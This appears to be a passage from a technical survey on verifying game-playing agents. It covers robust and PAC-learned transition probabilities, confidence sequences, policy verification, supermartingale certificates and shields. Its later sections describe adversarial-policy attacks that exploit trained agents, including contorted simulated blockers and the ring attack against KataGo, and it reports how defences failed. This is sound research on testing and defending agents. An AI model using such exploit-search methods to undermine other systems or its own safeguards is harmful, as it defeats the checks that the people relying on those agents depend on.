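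Letting every probability change by up to ε can introduce transitions that the original model rules out, unlike widening the intervals only for transitions it already allows. In the river model, the water always goes from high to normal quality when neither company treats its wastewater. Berthon and colleagues let each probability change by up to 0.05, including those that are 0 or 1, so the water may drop straight from high to low quality. The benchmark models in the January 2026 work kept transitions with probability 1 fixed at 1, as did the intervals for the small game above. If the careful way in that game could also fail outright with a probability of up to 0.01, the robust value with five steps would fall from 0.8 to 0.792.

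A modeller can allow for unlisted outcomes by counting them all as failures. If something unforeseen happens with probability at most ε at each step, the guaranteed probability of success over *k* steps is multiplied by (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>. With ε = 0.01 and five steps, a guarantee of 0.8 falls to about 0.76. The modeller still has to justify ε, and the method works only for chance events, because an opponent with an unlisted move can use it every time.

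## Learning the probabilities from data

An analyst who can run the real system, or a faithful test version of it, can build an uncertainty set by trying each action many times, counting the outcomes, and computing intervals that contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 99 per cent. Solving the robust game for these intervals gives a guaranteed value with the same confidence. Computer scientists call such a result "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if it is within a stated error of the truth with a stated confidence.

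### Sample sizes for the small game

Suppose nobody knows how often the quick way, an obstructed attempt and a sabotaged attempt succeed. The careful way always leads to "exposed", so it needs no data. If an action succeeds in a fraction *p̂* of *n* independent trials, then by Hoeffding's inequality its true probability *p* satisfies

|*p* − *p̂*| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. All three intervals have to be right at once. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so for a joint confidence of 99 per cent each interval can have δ = 0.01/3. An error of 0.1 then requires ln(600) / (2 × 0.1²), or about 320, trials of each action. An error of 0.01 requires about 32,000, because ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data.

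The table shows the resulting guarantees if the observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities.

| Trials of each action | Lower limits for quick, obstructed, sabotaged | Guarantee with three steps | Guarantee with five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 32,000 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| probabilities known exactly | 0.6, 0.5, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

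A fixed total of trials is sometimes better divided unequally among the actions. With five steps and 320 trials of each action, the opponent's best reply is sabotage, so the guarantee equals the lower limit for sabotage. More trials of the other two actions would not raise it. An analyst who plans 1,280 trials of sabotage from the start halves the error for that action and can guarantee 0.80.

### Actions with many next states

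When an action has many possible next states, small errors in separate intervals can add up. Suppose there are ten next states, all equally likely, and each interval allows an error of 0.1. The intervals then allow a distribution that gives five of the states probability 0.2 and the other five probability 0, at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the true distribution.

An alternative is to bound the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute errors and equals twice the total variation distance. For *m* possible next states, Weissman's inequality gives

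Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> |*P*(*s*′) − *P̂*(*s*′)| ≤ √( (2/*n*) · ln((2<sup>*m*</sup> − 2)/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula comes from applying a one-sided Hoeffding bound to each of the 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 2 sets of next states other than the empty set and the full one. With two next states, it is the same as Hoeffding's inequality.

With ten possible next states, about 577 trials are enough to put the estimated distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the true one, with 99 per cent confidence. Separate Hoeffding intervals would need about 9,500 trials to ensure this. But the worst case allowed by the L1 bound moves the full 0.1 of probability to the worst next state, even if that state never occurred in the 577 trials. A state with probability 0.013 has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of never occurring in that many trials, so an interval for that state alone could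 be far tighter.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prefer to estimate each probability separately. They cite earlier work in which the L1 method did poorly as the number of next states grew, and in which breaking each action into a chain of two-outcome steps helped.

### PAC model checking without a deadline

Without a deadline, a model that lacks one very rare transition can have a value of 0 when the true value is 1. No finite amount of data can rule out such a transition, so the guarantee needs an assumption that cannot come from the data.

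Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave the first algorithm with PAC guarantees for stochastic games of this kind. The players take turns, and the algorithm requires a positive lower bound *p*<sub>min</sub> on the non-zero transition probabilities. It repeats four steps.

1. Simulate runs and count the transitions. After the first round, choose the actions that currently look best for each player.
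2. Subtract the Hoeffding error from each observed frequency to get a lower limit on each transition probability.
3. Compute lower and upper bounds on the value with bounded value iteration. The lower limits add up to less than 1, so count the remaining probability as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound.
4. Stop if the two bounds are close enough. Otherwise, collect more data.

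In one of their examples, an action leads to success or failure with equal probability, and five trials give one success and four failures. At 90 per cent confidence, the margin of error is about 0.48, so the probability of failure is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the value is at most 0.68. An earlier algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps on this example before changing its bounds.

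The algorithm needs *p*<sub>min</sub> to handle loops, because it must establish with high confidence that it has seen every exit from an end component before it lowers the upper bounds there. If an action can leave the loop, it does so with probability at least *p*<sub>min</sub>, so *n* trials miss the exit with probability at most (1 − *p*<sub>min</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p*<sub>min</sub> = 0.01 and an error probability of 0.001, 688 trials are enough. But if the loop has an exit with probability 0.0001, those 688 trials will miss it 93 per cent of the time, and the algorithm may report a false bound with high confidence.

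The algorithm performs much better if its input also includes the number of next states for each action, because it can then check whether all of them have been observed. The table gives the distance between the bounds after at most 30 minutes on the five game problems. A distance of 1 means that the bounds give no information about the value.

| Game | States | Number of next states known | Only *p*<sub>min</sub> known |
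|---|---|---|---|
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 0 | 0.86 |
| cloud-5 | 8,842 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| mdsm-1 | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 |
| mdsm-2 | 62,245 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| team-form-3 | 12,476 | 0 | 1 |

### Checking the data repeatedly

An ordinary confidence interval can be invalid if an algorithm collects data until the interval is narrow enough, because when it stops depends on the data. If an interval is wrong with probability 0.01 after 100 trials and again with probability 0.01 after 200, the chance that at least one is wrong can be almost 0.02. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that with the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's, an analyst who keeps checking forever is certain to get a wrong interval eventually for some transition probabilities.

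Kueffner and colleagues found this flaw in the correctness proofs of six earlier papers. They could not make the flawed programs that use Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably in practice, because the inequality gives such conservative bounds. The 2019 method avoids the flaw by halving the permitted error probability in each round, although its original code contained a bug in this step.

A simple fix is to give the interval after *n* trials an error probability of δ/(*n*(*n* + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ over all *n*, so the analyst can check after every trial. In the small game, getting the error down to 0.1 then takes about 1,010 trials of each action instead of 320.

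Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that all contain the true probability with the stated confidence. One way to construct them is to imagine, for each candidate probability *q*, a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every trial at odds that are fair if *q* is the true probability. If it is, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 per cent, so the method discards any *q* for which the gambler reaches 100 units. This wastes less data than the simple repair, which does not account for successive intervals sharing most of their trials. On a set of MDPs, the new methods needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the 2019 method.

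Meggendorfer and colleagues had already reduced sample sizes in two other ways. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with intervals designed for counts of successes, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which excludes a probability if it would make the observed count too unlikely. On their benchmarks, Hoeffding's inequality required 1.2 to 1.44 times as many samples for the same worst-case precision. They also avoided estimating probabilities that cannot affect the answer, which usually saved many more samples. In a model of a network protocol with a deadline, 455 samples gave at least the precision that had previously required 61,140. In another model, the number fell only from 56,160 to 24,732.

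Their better intervals work equally well in games, but some of the other shortcuts do not. One ignores the probabilities inside an end component because all its states have the same value in an MDP, but in a two-player game those states can have different values.

### Learning a game with simultaneous moves

He and Parker extend PAC learning to games in which two players move simultaneously and may have different goals. Their algorithm looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. It requires the states, actions, rewards and possible transitions as input, and learns only the transition probabilities.

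The algorithm keeps an L1 confidence set for every state and pair of actions. If each reward is at most *R* and the game lasts *H* steps, an L1 error of *d* in every distribution changes a player's expected total by at most *RH*²*d*/2. The algorithm stops collecting data when this bound is at most a quarter of the permitted error ε, and then solves the robust game. Until then, it explores by building an auxiliary problem that gives a reward only for reaching a state and pair of actions it has tried too few times. It solves this problem for the least favourable probabilities in the confidence sets, then follows the resulting strategy to collect more runs.

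With high probability, the number of runs is at most about

*R*² *H*⁴ |*S*|² |*A*| / (*p*<sub>reach</sub> ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*| is the number of pairs of actions, and *p*<sub>reach</sub> is the guaranteed chance of reaching whatever is hardest to reach. The fourth power comes from the stopping test. The permitted L1 error is ε/(2*RH*²), and the number of samples grows with the square of its inverse. Doubling the length of the game therefore multiplies the bound by 16. In experiments on variants of one game, the number of runs grew roughly as *H*<sup>3.94</sup>.

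He and Parker tested the algorithm on six small games. The table gives one requirement for each, with ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. The last column shows how far the robust estimate of the total payoff was below the true value.

| Game | Requirement | Sampled runs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | reward until reaching a target | about 80 million | no equilibrium exists |
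| Delayed coordination | reward over 5 steps | 184 million | 0.0016 |
| Hide-or-run | win within 5 steps | 32 million | 0.0000 |
| Mixed equilibrium | reach targets, no deadline | 43 million | 0.0031 |
| Safe or risky | reach targets within 3 steps | 25 million | 0.0026 |
| Traffic merge | merge within 5 steps | 31 million | 0.0000 |

The algorithm looks for memoryless equilibria, and it correctly reported that the first game has no exact one. In hide-or-run without a deadline, where no strategy attains the value of 1, it returned a nearly optimal strategy that hides with probability 0.999.

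The shortfalls are far below the permitted 0.1, so the stopping test requires much more data than these games need. For *H* = 5 and *R* = 1, the L1 error must be at most 0.002. In a game with three states and four pairs of actions, this takes about 21 million visits to each combination of state and action pair. The test also depends entirely on the combination with the widest confidence set, even if that combination hardly affects the outcome. When the players have opposite goals, an analyst can collect less data by solving the game for the least and most favourable probabilities and stopping when the two values are close.

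The choice of exploration method matters most when progress requires several correct moves in a row. In a version of delayed coordination without a deadline, choosing actions at random took 730 million runs, compared with 43 million for He and Parker's method. In traffic merge, random choice took only about 2 per cent more runs than their method.

### Who plays the opponent during learning

In He and Parker's method, one learner controls both players throughout data collection, so it can make the opponent help reach a rarely visited state, which a real opponent has no reason to do. Ashok and colleagues likewise assume that the algorithm can choose the opponent's actions or that the opponent "plays fairly". They note that the opponent could otherwise avoid its best strategy while the algorithm is learning.

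Suppose the opponent in the small game only ever obstructs during the trials. The data contain nothing about sabotage, so its chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With 320 trials of the other two actions, the robust guarantee with five steps is 0.5, from taking the quick way. An analyst who treats obstruction as the opponent's fixed habit would predict success with probability 0.9. The agent's true chance against sabotage is 0.85. If sabotage were more damaging, that chance could be far lower, but the prediction would still be 0.9.

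Testers can play the opponent and try every move, but they must record which move they made each time. If the records for "exposed" show only whether the job succeeded, the estimate will depend on how often the testers chose to obstruct or sabotage. The testers' moves must also have the same effect as the real opponent's. If testers sabotage clumsily and the agent still succeeds 85 per cent of the time, more trials will make that figure more precise but won't show how often the agent would succeed against the real opponent's sabotage.

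### Events that never appeared

Suppose a dangerous failure did not occur in 1,000 independent trials of a single step. If the failure has probability *p* per step, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which is 0.05 when *p* is about 0.003. At 95 per cent confidence, the data are therefore consistent with a failure probability as high as 0.003 per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one failure could then be as high as 1 − 0.997<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.14. Reducing this upper bound to 0.01 requires about 14,900 trials without a failure.

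Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here because it doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. From the same 1,000 trials, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure of 0.039 per step, or 0.86 over 50 steps.

Pooling data from different states can hide a weakness that an opponent can exploit. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of ten in each of 100 states. The upper limit of 0.003 then applies to the average failure probability across those states. For any one state, ten trials without a failure give an upper limit of 0.26 at 95 per cent confidence. If the opponent can steer play towards the most fragile state, the limit on the average does not bound how often the agent fails. An analyst can apply the pooled limit to each state only with a separate reason to believe that all the states have the same failure probability.

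### The meaning of 99 per cent confidence

In a guarantee of 0.84 with 99 per cent confidence, the 0.84 describes runs of the agent, while the 99 per cent describes the procedure that produced the guarantee. If many teams each repeated that procedure with new data, at least 99 per cent of them would obtain intervals that contain the true probabilities. A team with unlucky data may have a false guarantee, and running the agent more often does not reduce this error, because every run relies on the same intervals.

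Even when each test has 99 per cent confidence, fewer than 99 per cent of the guarantees people act on may be true. Suppose a company tests 1,000 designs, none of which meets its requirement, and deploys every design that passes. On average, up to ten will pass, and all of their guarantees will be false. To have 99 per cent confidence that no bad design passes, the company has to divide the permitted 1 per cent error among all 1,000 tests.

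An analyst needs a prior distribution to calculate the probability that a particular guarantee is true. The prior describes how plausible each possible value of the transition probabilities was before the trials. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid this approach because they see no general way to justify a prior, but they recommend considering it when a prior is known.

### Dependent and outdated data

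Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials. Trials within one run of a game can be independent, even though earlier outcomes affect which states the run visits. If the state contains everything relevant, each use of an action in a given state is a new draw from the same distribution.

The inequality fails if the trials share a hidden cause. Suppose the 320 trials of the quick way come in batches of ten, and the trials in each batch succeed or fail together because they use the same server. Then there are only 32 independent results, and the error at the same confidence is about 0.32 instead of 0.1. The analyst can correct for this by counting each batch as one trial, but only if they know about the batches.

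Changes in the system limit how much old data can help. Suppose the true probability moves by up to 0.0001 from one trial to the next. Using the last *n* trials gives a statistical error of √(ln(600)/(2*n*)), plus an error of up to about 0.00005*n* because the data are out of date. The sum reaches its minimum of 0.10 at about 680 trials and grows after that, so no amount of past data can achieve the error of 0.01 that 32,000 trials would give in a stable system. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the probabilities stay fixed and leave changing ones to future work, as do He and Parker.

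## Checking a learned policy instead of a computed strategy

With five steps, the small game has a value of 0.85, so some strategy guarantees success with probability 0.85. A trained agent may play a different strategy. Training usually produces a neural network that does well against the opponents it was trained against, but another opponent may make it fail far more often. An analyst has to examine the policy the agent follows to find out what it guarantees.

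### The worst opponent for a fixed policy

Like any fixed strategy, a fixed policy turns the game into an MDP for the opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes this for games with simultaneous moves. In each state, the policy gives a probability for each of the controller's actions, and averaging over those actions gives each opponent action fixed transition probabilities.

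Let *u*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) be the probability that a policy π reaches the target within *k* steps against the most damaging opponent. In a turn-based game, the recursion is the same as before, except that the policy's own choice replaces the maximum:

*u*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*s*)(*a*) Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> Δ(*s*, *a*)(*s*′) · *u*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*s*′) if the controller chooses in *s*.

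The opponent still takes the minimum in its own states. If the network has memory, the state must include that memory, which usually makes an exact solution impossible.

Suppose a trained agent always takes the careful way. Its opponent in training always sabotaged, and the agent succeeded with probability 0.85. The table gives the agent's guarantee against every opponent.

| Steps left | start | obstruct | sabotage | exposed |
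|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With five steps, the agent guarantees only 0.75 because, after two obstructions, it starts a third careful attempt that it has no time to finish.

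Training could not have corrected this mistake, because sabotage always ends the game and the agent therefore never returned to "start" with three steps left or with one. Any policy that begins with the careful way scores 0.85 against this training opponent. Its guarantee is 0.85 if it would switch to the quick way after the second obstruction, 0.8 if it would switch after the first, and 0.75 if it would never switch.

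Game theorists call the gap between a policy's guarantee and the game's value its exploitability. Here it is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1.

### Listing the states that a policy can reach

In a finite model, a program can run the network on every state that play can reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool that does this for MDPs. The tool explores the states much as PRISM-games does, but in each state it runs the network and follows only the action the network chooses. The result is a Markov chain, which the model checker Storm then analyses. The method works for any type of network because it uses only the network's outputs.

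One test used Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. After 100,000 training episodes, the policy still fell into the water with probability 0.18.

The chain can be much smaller than the full model, because it leaves out everything the policy never does. For a taxi model, the chain has 252 states, compared with 8,576 in the full model. For a 10 × 10 grid with moving obstacles, the full model has 119 million transitions, too many for a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but the laptop could check the policy's chain, which has 29 million. The largest chain that Gross and colleagues checked has 1,771,561 states. It took 65 minutes to build and 5 minutes to analyse. A 12 × 12 grid, with almost three million states, was too large.

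An opponent reduces these savings because the program has to follow every move the opponent could make. The result is an MDP instead of a chain. COOL-MC can already analyse models with such open choices. In one example, the taxi's fuel gauge does not distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. The program allows every action that the policy would take at any of these levels, then computes the best and worst results.

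*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) later extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to treatment decisions in intensive care. The sepsis model is small enough for Storm to analyse in full, so the researchers could confirm that the policy's results were consistent with the best and worst results possible for any policy.

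### Bounding a network's outputs over a region

Listing every state is impossible when states include real numbers such as speed or angle. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups such states into regions and bounds the network's behaviour over each region as a whole.

Their networks consist of neurons that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, whichever is larger. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs can find the highest and lowest output for each action over a region, using a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is active. The softmax formula then turns the outputs into probabilities. If the output for one action is between 1 and 2 and the output for the only other action is between 0 and 0.5, the policy takes the first action with probability between 0.62 and 0.88. When an interval is too wide, the verification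 program splits the region.

The result is an MDP with probability intervals, much like the robust games described earlier. An imaginary adversary chooses which part of the region the system is in and picks probabilities from the intervals. Bacci and Parker prove that the adversary's highest probability of causing a failure within *k* steps is an upper bound on the real policy's failure probability from any state in the region.

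They tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows the range of bounds they obtained from different region shapes and settings.

| Task | Steps | Lowest bound on failure | Highest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0, in 33 minutes | 0.63, in 30 minutes |
| Avoid hitting the car in front | 7 | 0.031, in 152 minutes | 0.62, in 29 minutes |
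| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 0.057, in 69 minutes | 0.057, in 71 minutes |

For the ball, failure is provably impossible within 20 steps under one setting, but under another the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.63 for the same task. A high bound may therefore reflect coarse regions rather than a bad policy. The numbers of steps are generally the largest the program could handle in three hours.

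These tasks have no opponent, and the environment responds to each action in a known, deterministic way. The only randomness is in the policy's choice of actions. MOSAIC, an earlier method by Bacci and Parker (2020), handled deterministic policies whose actions sometimes fail.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues have also studied games in which neural networks serve as the players' sensors. A network might take a car's exact position and classify the car as "near" or "far". The algorithm divides the continuous space into regions that the network classifies in the same way, then computes a strategy that responds to the classifications. The game therefore includes the network's mistakes. But the guarantee covers only the computed strategy combined with that sensor network, not a policy trained separately.

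### Certificates that decrease on average

Another method looks for a particular function instead of calculating the probability of success. The function gives each state a number, roughly a measure of danger, that falls on average at every step. This makes it a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value.

For a fixed policy, the function *V* has to meet these conditions:

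- *V* is never negative, and it is at most 1 in the initial state.
- *V* is at least β in every failure state.
- In every other state outside the target, the expected next value of *V* is lower than the present value by at least ε, whatever the opponent does.

The policy then has a probability of at least 1 − 1/β of reaching the target without failing. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same bound for systems that change continuously in time.

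For an agent that always takes the careful way in the small game, a suitable function is *V*(start) = 1, *V*(exposed) = 0.95, *V*(success) = 0 and *V*(failure) = 6. The careful way lowers *V* from 1 to 0.95. From "exposed", obstruction gives an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and sabotage gives 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × 6 = 0.9. *V* falls by at least 0.05 in expectation at each step, so ε is 0.05. With β equal to 6, the agent eventually succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, slightly below the true probability of 0.85.

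The proof uses only the expected value of *V*, which starts at 1 and never rises. If the agent fails with probability *p*, the failures alone contribute 6*p* to the expected value, so *p* is at most 1/6. Play cannot continue forever, because the expected value would then have to fall below zero.

This certificate gives only weak guarantees about deadlines. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has failed within *k* steps and *q* the probability that it is still trying. Runs still going after *k* steps have used up 0.05*k* of the initial value of 1 on average, so 6*p* + 0.05*kq* ≤ 1. With *k* = 5, this allows *q* to be 1, so the certificate guarantees nothing about success within five steps. It guarantees a success probability of 0.83 only for deadlines of 120 steps or more, although the agent achieves 0.85 within six.

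Letting *V* depend on the number of steps left fixes this, as *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) does for continuous systems. In the small game, subtracting each value in the table above from 1 gives such a function. It starts at 0.25 with five steps left and proves the exact guarantee of 0.75.

In a continuous system, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as *V*. They must then prove that it meets the conditions in every state, not just in the states they sampled. One way is to check a grid of points and cover the gaps between them using limits on how quickly the functions change. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with two dimensions needs 10,000 checks and one with six needs a trillion, so this method suits only systems with few dimensions.

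Failing to find a certificate does not prove that the policy is bad, because a better function might exist. *Training with Hard Constraints* points out that deep policies often fail to reach high success probabilities, and that developers then retrain them with little guidance on what to change. It therefore also trains controllers together with their certificates. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise builds a lower bound on the probability of success into training, using an equation that suits environments with unknown dynamics.

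Certificates can also become outdated. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to reuse one after the system has changed. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers models whose probabilities depend on parameters, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checks during operation.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A developer can also replace the network with something easier to verify, such as a decision tree, which is a series of simple tests (for example, "is there more than one step left?") that ends in an action. A program can train a tree to imitate the network and then analyse the tree. Gleave and colleagues mention 2018 work that did this for reinforcement learning, but they consider such methods practical only in simple environments.

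The guarantee applies to the tree, not to the network it imitates. Suppose the network always takes the careful way, and the tree does the same except with one step left, when it takes the quick way. With five steps, the tree guarantees 0.85 and the network 0.75. The two would agree throughout the training runs, because those runs never return to "start". The developer therefore has to deploy the tree and accept any loss of performance in the states where it imitates the network badly.

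### Shields

A shield keeps the network but checks each proposed action against a table of permitted ones before the agent acts. If the action is not permitted, the shield substitutes another.

Backward induction provides the table for the small game. A shield that permits only optimal actions would let the agent take the careful way with five steps left and with three. With one step left, it would replace "careful" with "quick". The shielded agent guarantees 0.85, while the network alone still guarantees 0.75. Switching off the shield or miscounting the steps removes the improvement.

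A stricter shield interferes more often, so designers may permit actions that are slightly worse than the best. These losses can add up, so if each permitted action lowers the value by up to 0.01, a run with 50 decisions may lose up to 0.5.

A shield also depends on the game from which the designer computed it, and if that game is wrong, the shield can make the agent worse. Suppose the job succeeds after sabotage with probability 0.3, not the 0.85 in the model. An agent that has learned from experience to take the quick way would succeed with probability 0.6. The shield would force it to take the careful way instead, and the opponent could then reduce its probability of success to 0.3.

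### Testing against a sample of opponents

Many policies are too large for any of these methods, so developers test them by having them play games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a careful test of this kind. The researchers entered their agent in the public rankings of Generals.io, an online strategy game, and it came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its deployment. They also recalculated the ratings from 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players and computed lower confidence limits for the agent's win rates.

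Such limits apply only to the opponents the agent met, playing as they did in the tests. In the small game, suppose the agent that always takes the careful way succeeds in 8,500 of 10,000 tests against sabotage. The 95 per cent lower limit on its success rate is about 0.84, well above its guarantee of 0.75. More tests would only move the limit closer to 0.85.

Testing against a random opponent hardly helps to expose the weakness. If the opponent tosses a fair coin each time to choose between obstruction and sabotage, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.675), or about 0.844. The weakness appears only when the opponent obstructs twice in a row, which happens in at most a quarter of the runs. In a game with hundreds of moves, random play might never produce the damaging sequence.

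A tester can instead search for the worst opponent. If the tester finds an opponent that holds the agent to a success probability of 0.75, the agent guarantees at most 0.75. A failed search proves nothing, since a better search might succeed. But the search needs no model of the network's inner workings, so researchers can use it on agents far beyond the reach of verification. They train a second agent against a frozen copy of the first, as Littman did in his ball game, and call the result an adversarial policy.

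### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues trained policies to beat existing ones in two-player games between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the existing policies for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacking policies trained for 20 million steps, under 3 per cent as many. They could observe the victim's actions but not its network's weights, and were rewarded only for winning.

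In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over or failed to reach the line.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. This masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78 per cent of its games, but beat the adversarial blocker 99 per cent of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. The experiment also proves that a runner could easily beat this opponent within the rules of the game.

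Strange behaviour alone was not enough to win, since opponents in the same game that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time. The attack's success also varied. In simulated sumo, where a robot loses if it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

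Training the victim further against an adversary protected it from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that beat it, this time by physically obstructing it.

### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger agent might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and it plays better the more positions it visits.

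The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During a game, they could only place stones or pass. Their first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule, similar to a shield, that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with search. But a new adversary, trained against the protected version, exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

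| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | none | 100% |
| Protected | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |

The 97.3 per cent figure comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. At 4,096 positions, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, so lack of skill does not explain these losses.

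The adversary plays badly, and amateurs using ordinary strategies beat it, while KataGo's policy does not. The rules of Go are exact, and every move that beat KataGo was legal, so the failure lay in the policy and not in the model of the game. Other attacks change the game. *When Actions Disappear* (2026), for example, studies an attacker that removes some of the victim's legal moves.

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. The win rates give a lower limit on it. A cleverer attacker might win more often and need less computing power.

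### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. By May 2023, the new network beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of games even without search. Further training produced an adversary that won 47 per cent of games against this network when the network searched 4,096 positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, training new adversaries against each. They tested later KataGo networks that had trained on many more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. Finally, they trained a program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board.

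| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

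The second row comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. All these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network, when the network searched 512 positions, by exploiting an unrelated weakness. The network gave away two stones for no reason and then could not legally recapture.

The nine-round experiment shows why success against known attacks is weak evidence that a policy will withstand new ones. With enough search, each new defender usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, often in more than 95 per cent of games. The separate attacker had never played any of the intermediate defenders and used less than 5 per cent of the final defender's computing power, yet it beat the final defender in four games out of five at the lower search level. The new rings looked much like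 the old ones to a human and were no harder for a human to handle.

The defences did make attacks harder, and search sometimes helped a great deal, as the drop from 81 to 4 per cent shows. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust by training on enough different attacks. The bottleneck was finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while an attacker probes it, so that the attacker no longer faces a fixed policy. The state in the MDP analysis at the start of this section would then have to include the learning process.

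### Later evidence

A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may recognise rings better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that their design lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. They measured this on 24 existing games played by Wang and colleagues' adversary and did not train a new attacker. New attackers broke every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried, so the lower figure may not hold against a new attacker.

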